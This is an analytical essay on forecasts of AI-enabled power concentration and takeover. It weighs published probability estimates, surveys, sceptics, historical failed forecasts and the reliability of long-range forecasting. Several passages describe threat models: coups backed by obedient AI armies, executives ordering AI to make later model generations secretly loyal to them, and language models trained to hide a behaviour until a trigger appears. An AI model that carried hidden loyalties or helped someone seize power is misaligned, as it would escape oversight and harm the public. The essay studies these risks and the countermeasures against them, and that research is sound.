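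The date of that crisis depends heavily on how fast AI replaces workers. It would come in about 2031 under the writer's own assumption, 2038 under the public estimates of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 2041 under what the writer calls the Davos consensus. The writer admits that the 60% threshold is a choice and that the dates could be off by several years.

The threshold also barely distinguishes the feared outcome from the present, since the ten largest national economies already produce about two-thirds of the world's output. If countries count as entities, whether the forecast comes true depends entirely on its vaguer wording about self-reinforcement and voters.

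The simulation assumes that a small lead in AI compounds, but since 2024 rivals have typically matched a leading developer's model in about two months, and these leads have not grown. The writer's probabilities also don't quite add up. He or she gives 15% to competing autocracies, 10% to a sudden public awakening, 10% to shortages of energy or computing power and 15% to successful reform. Unless these overlap, only 50% is left for stable autocracy.

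LessWrong automatically rejected the post under a rule against text written with the help of language models, so the post may have received little of the criticism that the writer asked for. The writer did list what would change the estimate, including specific rates of growth in lobbying, which few people who publish such probabilities do.

### What surveys have asked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. They judged 24 risks, including "power centralization".

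Experts who rated the risk of power centralisation gave it, on average, an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12–25%) of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks. With practical and affordable measures, the average fell to 11%. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

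These numbers measure the chance of something broader than takeover. The risk is defined as any concentration of power and resources that makes society more unequal. The harm counts as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as "authoritarian lock-in". The $100 billion threshold is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so an expert's estimate could include a future in which a few companies overcharge everyone and all the world's governments stay in place.

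Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that lock-in might belong with events that kill 100 million people rather than one million. They also report that forecasters in tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths estimated a 0.01 to 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The highest of these estimates is about one-fiftieth of 18%. The definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap, because the tournaments also involved different people and a different set of dangers.

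Another survey, from December 2024, asked AI researchers for the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The survey is even less useful for forecasting takeover by a few people, because its result combines extinction with loss of power and doesn't show who would hold power afterwards.

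### The sceptics

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to putting precise-looking numbers on catastrophe. Its two writers have spent much of their careers answering environmentalists who expected technology to cause disaster, and they say they have no special knowledge of AI. In their experience, a new risk usually resembles older ones, and the useful remedies are less sweeping than either alarmed or dismissive people think. They want forecasters to examine each path to disaster and the assumptions behind the numbers.

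They accept that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI that has no will of its own, so their objection weakens the probability estimate more than the claim that there is a danger. Nonplus sets out the paths one by one, as they recommend, but the probability of each path still depends on judgement.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect AI to spread only as fast as organisations and laws can adapt, even if the models improve much faster. They also distinguish an AI system's capabilities from the power people give it, and think people can limit that power while capabilities grow.

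If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a company could build a far better model than anyone else and still need years to turn it into control over other people, which would give courts, rivals and voters time to respond. They also argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands for safety would itself concentrate power. They expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections, a prediction that is easy to test.

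Slow adoption is a better argument against takeover by a company than against takeover by a head of government, because a company has to wait for customers, while a president can order an army to use a new system. But armies have often been slow to reorganise around new weapons, so an order might not speed up adoption by many years.

Later in 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the people behind *AI 2027* wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether it will arrive soon. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept something like nonplus's 23% and still think takeover very unlikely, because they doubt that the condition attached to that estimate will be met.

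In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that concentration of power is the greatest risk but denies that AI naturally produces a single winner. He argues that competition between developers of closed models already makes a monopoly less likely, and that open-weight models make one even less likely. He also thinks that broad access helps people defend their computer systems. He would reconsider if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a real risk of extinction.

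The short leads since 2024 support Naam. The LessWrong post replies that an open-weight model doesn't give people the computing power, money and customers they need to use it at scale. Those resources matter more in a contest between millions of AI systems than in one where a single good model is enough. Naam's argument also has little bearing on a president who takes control of several competing companies at once, or on an autocracy that never allowed competition.

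### Warnings from OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, executives at AI companies were also arguing about who should hold power. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi quotes an Axios report that top AI executives were criticising a view they considered common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give some of its decision-making power to superintelligent AI. He thinks this criticism was largely OpenAI's. He also quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who took some of Sam Altman's recent interviews as thinly veiled criticism of Amodei on the subject.

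Altman's remarks are weak evidence about what Anthropic intends. He has an obvious interest in making people fear the plans of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, because they may then prefer to buy from OpenAI or support stricter regulation of Anthropic. Jan Leike, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, has rejected the idea of handing control to AI. Altman's remarks also concern rule by AI more than rule by a few people.

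Dean Ball, writing in his own name rather than OpenAI's, said that his team regards concentration of power as the largest and most serious long-run risk from AI. His main worry is a state that no longer needs its people's labour or consent. Such a state would need a supplier of AI, and one of nonplus's two largest routes to takeover is a partnership between a head of government and a leading AI company. OpenAI could be that company, so it has a commercial reason to play down this risk. Ball's warning is somewhat more credible because it goes against that interest, but he gave no probability or date.

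### Why an average would mean nothing

Many other published numbers concern AI that acts for itself. According to Qubit, members of Kokotajlo's team put the chance that misaligned AI drives humanity extinct at 10 to 30%. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's forecast, which gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. That forecast has an unusually clear deadline, but it concerns what an AI could do, not whether anyone would use it to take over.

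| Forecast | Probability | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus | 23% | Fewer than 25 people control humanity's future | None for the takeover | Superintelligence by 2100, and AI that obeys its controllers |
| Davidson | 10% | AI-enabled coup in the United States | None | None |
| LessWrong simulation post | 55 to 65% | At most ten entities irreversibly control over 60% of economic power | 20 years | None |
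| Saeri and colleagues | 18% | Catastrophic harm from power centralisation | Late 2030 | No new measures against AI risks |
| Christiano, as Patel summarises him | About 33% | An AI exists that could overthrow the government | November 2027 | Nobody slows down |

The first four estimates average about 28%, using the midpoint of the third, but they are for different events, so the average isn't the probability of any one of them. A coup in the United States might leave the rest of the world independent, and an autocracy could win control of the future without a coup in Washington. Ten companies could hold most of the world's economic power while still competing fiercely.

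Converting all of them to yearly rates makes the comparison more misleading. An 18% chance over five years is about 3.9% a year, and at that rate the chance over 30 years would be 70%. That is seven times Davidson's 10%, if his number covers the same period. Someone who took both as estimates of takeover would see a large disagreement, but the experts and Davidson may have had different events in mind.

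The two forecasts are also hard to combine because nonplus assumes that AI obeys its controllers and Christiano does not. Anyone combining them would first have to estimate how likely AI is to obey, then use a separate probability of takeover for each case.

The forecasts are also not all independent. Davidson works at Forethought, which published nonplus's post in its newsletter, so the two have probably read much of the same research. An average would count their shared assumptions twice. To get a useful average, someone would have to ask a varied group of forecasters the same question with the same deadline.

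### Three questions with answers by 2029

A good forecasting question needs an event, a date, a source that will publish the answer and a threshold that leaves little to argue about. A takeover is hard to describe this way, especially if it happens gradually. For example, nobody could name the day of the takeover in a future that Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, described to 80,000 Hours. In that future, Americans still vote, and choose whoever offers them the most material benefits, while a small group of oligarchs makes the important decisions.

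The earlier steps are easier. Each of these questions tests one step that a published forecast relies on:

| Step | Question | Source | Answer due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gains a lead | Will the best Chinese model score at least two points more than the best model from any other country? | Epoch Capabilities Index | 31 December 2028 |
| The lead lasts | Will a developer release a model in 2027 or 2028 that no rival's model equals for 180 days? | Epoch's scores and release dates | 30 June 2029 |
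| The lead becomes control over others | Will OpenAI and Anthropic together spend at least nine times as much on federal lobbying in 2027 as in 2025? | Lobbying reports filed with the US Senate | 20 January 2028 |

The question about China comes from nonplus's autocracy route. Epoch estimated that open-weight models were eight points and four months behind, which suggests that two points correspond to about a month. With a smaller threshold, an error in the index could decide the answer. Epoch sometimes recalculates old scores, so the question should use the scores it shows on 31 December 2028. A Chinese lead on that date would make the route more plausible but would not show that the lead would last or that anyone had gained power from it.

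The 180-day question tests whether a lead can last longer than the three months that Kokotajlo's audience expected. Its threshold is close to the six-month head start in Bostrom's example. GPT-4's lead would have met the threshold, but none of the eight leads since would have. The question excludes unreleased models, so a "no" would be weaker evidence than a "yes".

The lobbying question comes from the simulation, whose writer would raise the estimate if lobbying by AI companies kept growing more than threefold a year for another two years, or more than ninefold in total. OpenAI's lobbying spending grew sevenfold between 2023 and 2024, but from a very small base. Lobbying spending doesn't show how much political power companies gained, since they can spend a great deal and still lose. It also leaves out donations to election campaigns. A better question would be whether the companies got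 the laws they wanted, but people would argue about the answer.

Revenue would be a poor test of the third step, because it measures how much people buy from a company but not whether they could stop. 80,000 Hours points out that no company earns even 1% of world GDP, so a forecaster could ask when an AI company will pass that mark. But a company that passed it could still pay its taxes and obey the courts.

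Suppose a forecaster gives the 180-day question a 40% chance of a "yes" if one AI project is going to win, and a 10% chance if not. If she starts out 10% confident that one project will win, a "yes" raises her confidence to about 31% and a "no" lowers it to about 7%. Those inputs are also guesses, but she has to write them down before she knows the answer, which makes it harder to explain away a surprise. If nonplus and Naam both answered the three questions now, anyone could compare their Brier scores by mid-2029.

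### Betting on takeover itself

Prediction markets offer another way to get a probability. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and people usually read a price of 10 cents as a 10% chance. This works fairly well for elections, but it would work badly for takeover.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI-enabled coup succeeds in the United States within 30 years, and it costs 10 cents. A trader who is certain that no coup will happen can bet against it by paying 90 cents now to receive $1 in 30 years, a return of 0.35% a year. If government bonds pay 4% a year, 90 cents would grow to about $2.92 over the same period, so the trader buys bonds instead of betting against the contract, even though he thinks its price is too high.

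The error could be very large. At 4% interest, a trader who believes the true chance is 10% should pay no more than about 28 cents to bet against a coup. The price of a bet on a coup could therefore rise to 72 cents before he could expect to profit by correcting it. A market that paid interest on deposits would reduce this problem.

Traders who bet correctly on a coup may be unable to collect their winnings. The new ruler might close the market, seize their money or punish people who had bet on his success. If a winner has a one in five chance of being paid, a $1 contract on an event with a 10% chance is worth 2 cents. The price could therefore be much too low as well as much too high, and an outsider could not tell which.

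Someone would also have to declare that the takeover had happened. Stead and Hobbs's definition requires the loss of power to become entrenched. That might take years to establish, and a judge living under the new ruler would have good reason to keep quiet.

The three questions about earlier steps mostly avoid these problems. If a contract on one of them costs 10 cents and has two years to run, a trader who correctly bets against it earns about 5.4% a year, which is more than the bond pays. A trader who correctly bets that the step will happen can still expect to be paid.

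## What past failures show about present forecasts

People who doubt that anyone will use AI to take over often point out that such forecasts are old and that nobody has taken over yet. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have often forecast that a new technology would let one actor dominate everyone else.
2. These forecasts have nearly always failed.
3. The forecast about AI is another of the same kind.
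4. So the forecast about AI will probably fail too.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) opens by listing ways in which people expected industrial technology to destroy civilisation: nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and, last, AI. But nobody wins in any of the earlier disasters, so civilisation's survival is little evidence about whether a president could use AI to stay in office for ever. A sceptic about takeover needs a narrower list, of failed forecasts that one actor would take control.

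The narrower list supports the first premise, but the second is too strong. Of fourteen forecasts of dominance made between 1904 and 2025, none has come true, but only five have failed (those of Mackinder, Douhet, Burnham, Schlesinger, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck). Another four were conditional, and their conditions were not met (Wells, Russell, Johnson and Drexler). Three were too vague to check (Dubarle, Putin and OpenAI's founders), and two are not yet due (Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027*).

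Even fourteen clear failures would not make a takeover less likely than if nobody had forecast one. If one new technology in fifty lets somebody take over, and forecasters predict a takeover from all fifty, they will be wrong 98% of the time, but the chance for the next technology will still be 2%. Their record would only be a reason to ignore their forecasts and judge AI by the base rate and the arguments about AI itself.

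### Counting the failures

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule in the eighteenth century for estimating a chance from a few past cases. After s successes in n cases, the chance that the next case succeeds is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule starts by treating every success rate r between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each failure then makes the high rates less plausible. After n failures and no successes, a rate r has a weight of (1 − r)^n, and the weighted average of all the rates is

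∫ r(1 − r)^n dr ÷ ∫ (1 − r)^n dr = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Before the current forecasts about AI, people expected dominance from at least eight technologies: railways, bombers, transport aircraft, the atomic bomb, spacecraft, Soviet computers, Japanese computers and molecular assemblers. None of them gave one actor lasting control over everyone else, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10% chance that the next such forecast will come true. A generous judge might count Douhet's forecast about bombers as a success because of Japan's surrender in 1945, which would double the estimate to 20%.

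Laplace's rule of succession still gives the next forecast a 10% chance after eight failures in a row, because it starts at 50% before there are any cases. That is as high as Davidson's made-up figure for a coup in the United States. Someone who started at 1%, as firmly as if they had already seen one success in a hundred cases, would only have dropped to 1/108, or 0.93%. Eight failures are also compatible with much higher rates. If every such forecast had a 23% chance of coming true, eight in a row would still fail about 12% of the time.

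The eight cases also overlap, which makes their failure weaker evidence against present forecasts. Douhet and Wells both wrote about aircraft, and the alarms over Soviet and Japanese computers came from the same country within about twenty years. Statisticians who survey people from the same households make a rough correction for this by dividing the number of cases, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between cases. If ρ is 0.3, the eight cases count as about 2.6 independent ones, and Laplace's rule gives a 22% chance that the next such forecast will come true.

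Colonial conquests change the answer far more:

| Cases counted | Successes | Cases | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight technologies | 0 | 8 | 10% |
| Only those where somebody gained the lead in question | 0 | 3 | 20% |
| The eight, plus Cortés and Pizarro | 2 | 10 | 25% |
| The eight, plus 54 colonial wars | 50 | 62 | 80% |

The three cases in the second row are the Soviet hold on the Heartland, the Allies' command of the air over Germany and the American atomic monopoly. The last row is a hypothetical example in which Europeans conquered fifty societies in the nineteenth century and four held out.

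The first row shows how often forecasts of dominance come true. The last two rows count conquests whether or not anyone forecast them, and the last mostly shows how often a very large lead brings control. A sceptic can object that AI developers are about two months apart, whereas the Sudanese at Omdurman were decades behind. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that a two-month lead might soon be equivalent to one of decades. The right reference class therefore depends on how fast AI will improve itself, which the two already disagree about.

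Counting years instead of cases does not give a reliable estimate, because the result depends on the starting date. After n years without a takeover of the world, the same rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that one happens in the next m years. For the next 30 years, the chance is about 20% if the count starts at Mackinder's lecture in 1904, and 0.6% if it starts at the first states, about 5,000 years ago.

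### Which forecasts people remember

Any list of old forecasts is selective. People remember a prediction that airmen will rule the world from Basra because it is so wrong, but a correct prediction may look like common sense afterwards. In 1898 the writer Hilaire Belloc gave a character in a comic poem the lines "Whatever happens, we have got / The Maxim gun, and they have not." This was largely right about colonial wars over the next few years, but collections of predictions about technology seldom include it.

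Suppose people made 100 forecasts of dominance and 10 came true. If later writers remember a third of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they will know of 30 failures and one success. The success rate will look like about 3% when it was 10%.

Forecasts can also become famous because they were right. People still read Orwell on the atomic bomb partly because he predicted a stalemate between super-states, and they have forgotten many duller essays from 1945. Nobody has taken a random sample of old forecasts of dominance, so we can't say which of these biases is larger.

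A successful takeover might also destroy the evidence that anyone warned of it. The Florentine Codex, a sixteenth-century account of Aztec life, describes how the ruler Itzcoatl burned the older painted histories about a century before Cortés arrived. Any recorded warning against the rise of Itzcoatl's dynasty could have burned with them. The same codex, written decades after the Spanish conquest, lists eight omens that supposedly foretold it, but many historians think people invented them to make sense of the defeat.

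This explains how warnings could be missing from societies that one actor did take over, but not why nobody rules the world today. If humanity had gone extinct, nobody would be left to notice, but most of a world dictator's billions of subjects would know they had a ruler. The absence of a world dictator is therefore evidence about how likely a takeover is, though only with the technologies people have had so far.

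### Threats that people averted

A forecast may also fail because people believed it and acted to prevent what it predicted. Such a failure is not evidence that the danger was imaginary. But anyone whose forecast fails can offer this explanation, so the explanation needs its own evidence.

Destruction of the ozone layer is a good example of a threat that people averted. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases in refrigerators and spray cans would break down the ozone. The United States banned most spray cans containing the gases in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed an international agreement to cut production of the gases. The gases' concentration in the atmosphere later fell, and the ozone began to recover. Researchers had measured the damage before the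 agreement and saw it slow afterwards.

The fear of computer failures on 1 January 2000 is a less clear case. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. But little went wrong in Italy or Russia either, which had started late and done much less. This suggests that the danger was smaller than many people feared, but does not prove it, because those countries also received corrected software from foreign suppliers.

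Similar evidence exists for some of the forecasts of dominance:

| Feared winner | What opponents did | Later evidence | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, with an atomic bomb | Built their own bomb and sabotaged German supplies of heavy water | Germany had given up on a wartime bomb before the sabotage | Not averted, because Germany was never close |
| The Soviet Union, from the Heartland | Rebuilt western Europe and kept American troops there | Soviet control stopped roughly where the Western armies stood | Possibly averted |
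| The Soviet Union, with computers | Studied the problem and may have spent more on research | Soviet ministries blocked their own network | Never real |
| Japan, with reasoning computers | Started research programmes of their own | The Japanese approach did not work | Never real |

The German case is the most instructive. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and this fear later drove the Manhattan Project. The German army decided in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and in November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from having one. The warning was reasonable given what physicists knew in 1939, but the response to it gave the United States an atomic monopoly. OpenAI's founders likewise responded to their fear of DeepMind by creating a second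 powerful AI developer.

The forecast of AI-enabled coups could become impossible to score if countermeasures work. Davidson and colleagues call the risk significant "absent intervention" and think that countermeasures, such as testing AI systems for hidden loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers, could make it very low. They add that leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. If so, good safeguards would prevent even the failed attempts that might have shown the danger was real.

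Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that the threat is real, and that a real threat would lead to a coup 60% of the time without safeguards and 10% of the time with them. If no coup happens, she should lower her estimate to about 29% if the country had no safeguards, but only to about 47% if it had them.

Researchers could learn more by comparing countries than by looking at one. If several governments automate their armies, some with safeguards and some without, and coups happen only in the countries without them, the warnings were probably right. If no coups have happened anywhere after many years, the threat was probably exaggerated. Researchers could also look for near misses, such as a developer's test that finds a hidden loyalty somebody planted in an AI system on purpose.

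### Whether AI belongs in the same class

The third premise is that AI is another case of the same kind. The main argument against it is that every past ruler needed people who could refuse, and AI may remove that need.

Seizing and keeping power requires people to guard the palace, collect taxes and run the power stations. They can leak a plan, work slowly or change sides, as many South Korean soldiers did in a small way in December 2024. A would-be ruler therefore has to win over or frighten many of them. If AI systems could do all of this work and obeyed one person, that person would need nobody's consent and could even replace the allies who had helped him to power.

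A plot is much easier to hide when it needs fewer people. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is about 0.004% with 1,000 participants (0.99^1,000) and about 90% with ten. These numbers are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence one another.

According to Davidson and colleagues, AI could also help hide a plot inside a company. An executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to the one after. If the company then supplied an army, the army's robots might also be loyal to him. Researchers have already trained language models that hide a behaviour until a certain signal appears, but that is still far from a loyalty that survives several generations of models and an army's own tests.

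In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar answered the objection that earlier automation also made a few people rich without ending democracy. She said workers have always had labour to sell, which nobody can take from them and which gives them bargaining power. Earlier machines replaced some kinds of labour, but she expects AI to replace nearly all of it. A billionaire today cannot turn money into workers quickly, because people have particular skills, refuse some jobs and take years to raise. With AI, he could pay for more computing power and run more copies of the system.

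MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a different reason to treat AI as a new case. Unlike railways and bombs, AI may do research. He estimates that human research effort is growing at less than 5% a year and that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. He expects this to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

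MacAskill points out that if everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. At ten times the speed, the American atomic monopoly would have lasted about five months, but the Soviet programme would also have been ten times as fast. But legislatures, courts and voters would not speed up as much. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, with Kennedy still thinking at the usual pace. MacAskill's argument is therefore stronger against checks that depend on people deliberating than against checks from rivals, who could use AI to keep up.

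### The replies to the argument from novelty

Rivals and governments would have AI too. A court could use it to examine a president's orders, and a competitor could use it to find hidden loyalties in another company's models. Developers could also train AI soldiers to refuse illegal orders, which would preserve some of the check that human soldiers now provide. Hadshar doubts that access would be equal, because richer actors can buy more computing power and the leading developers will probably be well ahead of most other organisations. Davidson and colleagues think the risk is higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several.

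Like Naam's argument from competition, this reply is weaker when the actor is a head of government. A president who commanded an automated army might have no rival inside the country able to stop him, unless the law had divided control of that army beforehand.

Slow adoption would also delay the danger. Davidson and colleagues accept that loyal or secretly loyal AI becomes a threat only once it is much more capable than in 2025 and institutions like armies and ministries have deployed it. It would also need robots for physical work. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production could bring below $1, but no robot can yet do everything a soldier or a mechanic does. But they worry that military competition would rush deployment. A plotter might not need to wait for full automation either, since a few battalions can be enough for a coup.

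Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object more generally to arguments like these. They argue that evidence for one step of a disaster does not automatically support the other steps, and that many scenarios depend on abilities nobody has demonstrated. They also point out that handing work to AI does not by itself disempower people who can still overrule or replace the system. Their article is mainly about humanity as a whole, but their objection also applies to takeover by one person. If AI removed the need for cooperation, conversion would be much easier, but someone would still have to get hold of the systems and decide to use them.

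Earlier writers also claimed that a new technology would change what rulers could do. Orwell thought the atomic bomb might make revolt impossible. He was wrong, partly because colonial governments still needed soldiers and officials to hold a country. Drexler worried in 1986 that machines would let rulers do without their people. That worry has not been tested, because no machine has yet replaced most workers.

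### Why the absence of a takeover is weak evidence

If a takeover requires AI that can replace most workers, nobody could have carried one out so far. People who think such AI would be very dangerous and people who think it would be harmless would both have expected no takeover by 2026, so the lack of one is not evidence for either view.

Allowing for a small chance that existing AI was already capable enough to enable a takeover changes little. Suppose that chance was 2%, and that dangerous AI would have led to a takeover in a quarter of such cases. The chance of no takeover so far was then 99.5% if AI is dangerous and 100% if it is harmless. An observer who began 20% sure of the danger should now be about 19.9% sure.

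Hadshar would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed permanently at its present level, and would expect concentration within the historical range. That makes the claim that AI will enable a takeover fairer to test, because years without a takeover would count as evidence against it once an army or a government could do most of its work without people. If the claim's supporters kept saying after that point that takeover needed still better AI, sceptics could reasonably stop listening.

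### How well people forecast decades ahead

Takeover forecasts are long-range forecasts, so general studies of long-range forecasting may show how far to trust them. The most careful work is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked 284 experts for probabilities of political and economic events, some up to 25 years ahead, for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). People often cite his finding that accuracy fell towards chance after about five years.

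Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that the fall in accuracy was smaller than he had assumed. Tetlock's book mostly covers forecasts of up to five years, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Most questions in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which made "superforecasters" famous, ran for only one to six months.

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. A takeover using AI resembles both cases, because it depends on a technology that experts can watch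 and on political upheavals that they may not foresee.

Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, also looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concluded that we can learn very little from them. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, and few had much reason to try to be accurate. Many forecasts were too vague to check, such as one from 1964 that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000.

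Clearly stated forecasts were sometimes accurate. A 1980 forecast of world population in 2000 was 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But population follows a steady trend, and simply extending that trend might have worked as well. Muehlhauser found that forecasts could rarely be compared with a simple extrapolation, so even an accurate set of forecasts might show only that the questions were easy.

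Karnofsky is more optimistic in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right about the future. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and Karnofsky counted predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

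| Writer | Correct, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses | Correct, counting those as wrong | Correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 35% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% | 40% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected ground vehicles to hover. Karnofsky thinks that if casual guesses did this well, careful forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously. But Karnofsky's figures depend on generous choices. He left out ambiguous cases and near misses, and most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually filled in an average one.

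Ray Kurzweil's track record depends heavily on how his predictions are scored. Supporters have credited him with 86% accuracy, but on a strict reading of the list behind that claim, only 4 of 59 predictions came true. Karnofsky, using other people's ratings, reports that about half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true, but that his false predictions for 2019 outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil often assumed that fast growth would continue or accelerate, an assumption that many forecasts about AI share.

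Muehlhauser and Karnofsky also draw different lessons from *The Year 2000* (1967), by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, whose predictions came true about 45% of the time. Muehlhauser interprets them as at least 90% confident and calls them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky thinks 45% is respectable for interesting predictions. Both can be right, because the same predictions would have scored much better with lower probabilities. If Kahn and Wiener gave every prediction 90%, their average Brier score was about 0.45 (lower is better), and if they had given each one 45%, it would have been about 0.25.

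These studies are less independent than they look. Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy when he published his study, and Tetlock and colleagues thank the organization for supporting their analysis. Open Philanthropy bases its grants partly on long-range forecasts, so it has an interest in such forecasts being reliable. Muehlhauser's mostly negative conclusion suggests that this interest did not determine the results.

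*Futurism's Track Record* reports an informal impression that past futurists were fairly good at judging what would become technically possible, but often expected it too soon and showed little ability to predict its long-term effects on society. Mackinder's and Douhet's forecasts fit this pattern. This impression may matter more for forecasts of takeover through AI than any average does, because those forecasts are mostly about a long-term effect on society, namely who ends up in charge.

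More debate may not resolve disagreements about the threat from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months explaining their estimates to one another. Neither group's estimates of the threat from AI changed much. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

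In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, though the specialists were closer. This is a reason to distrust sceptics who say that powerful AI is far away, but it is much weaker evidence about what people will do with powerful AI.
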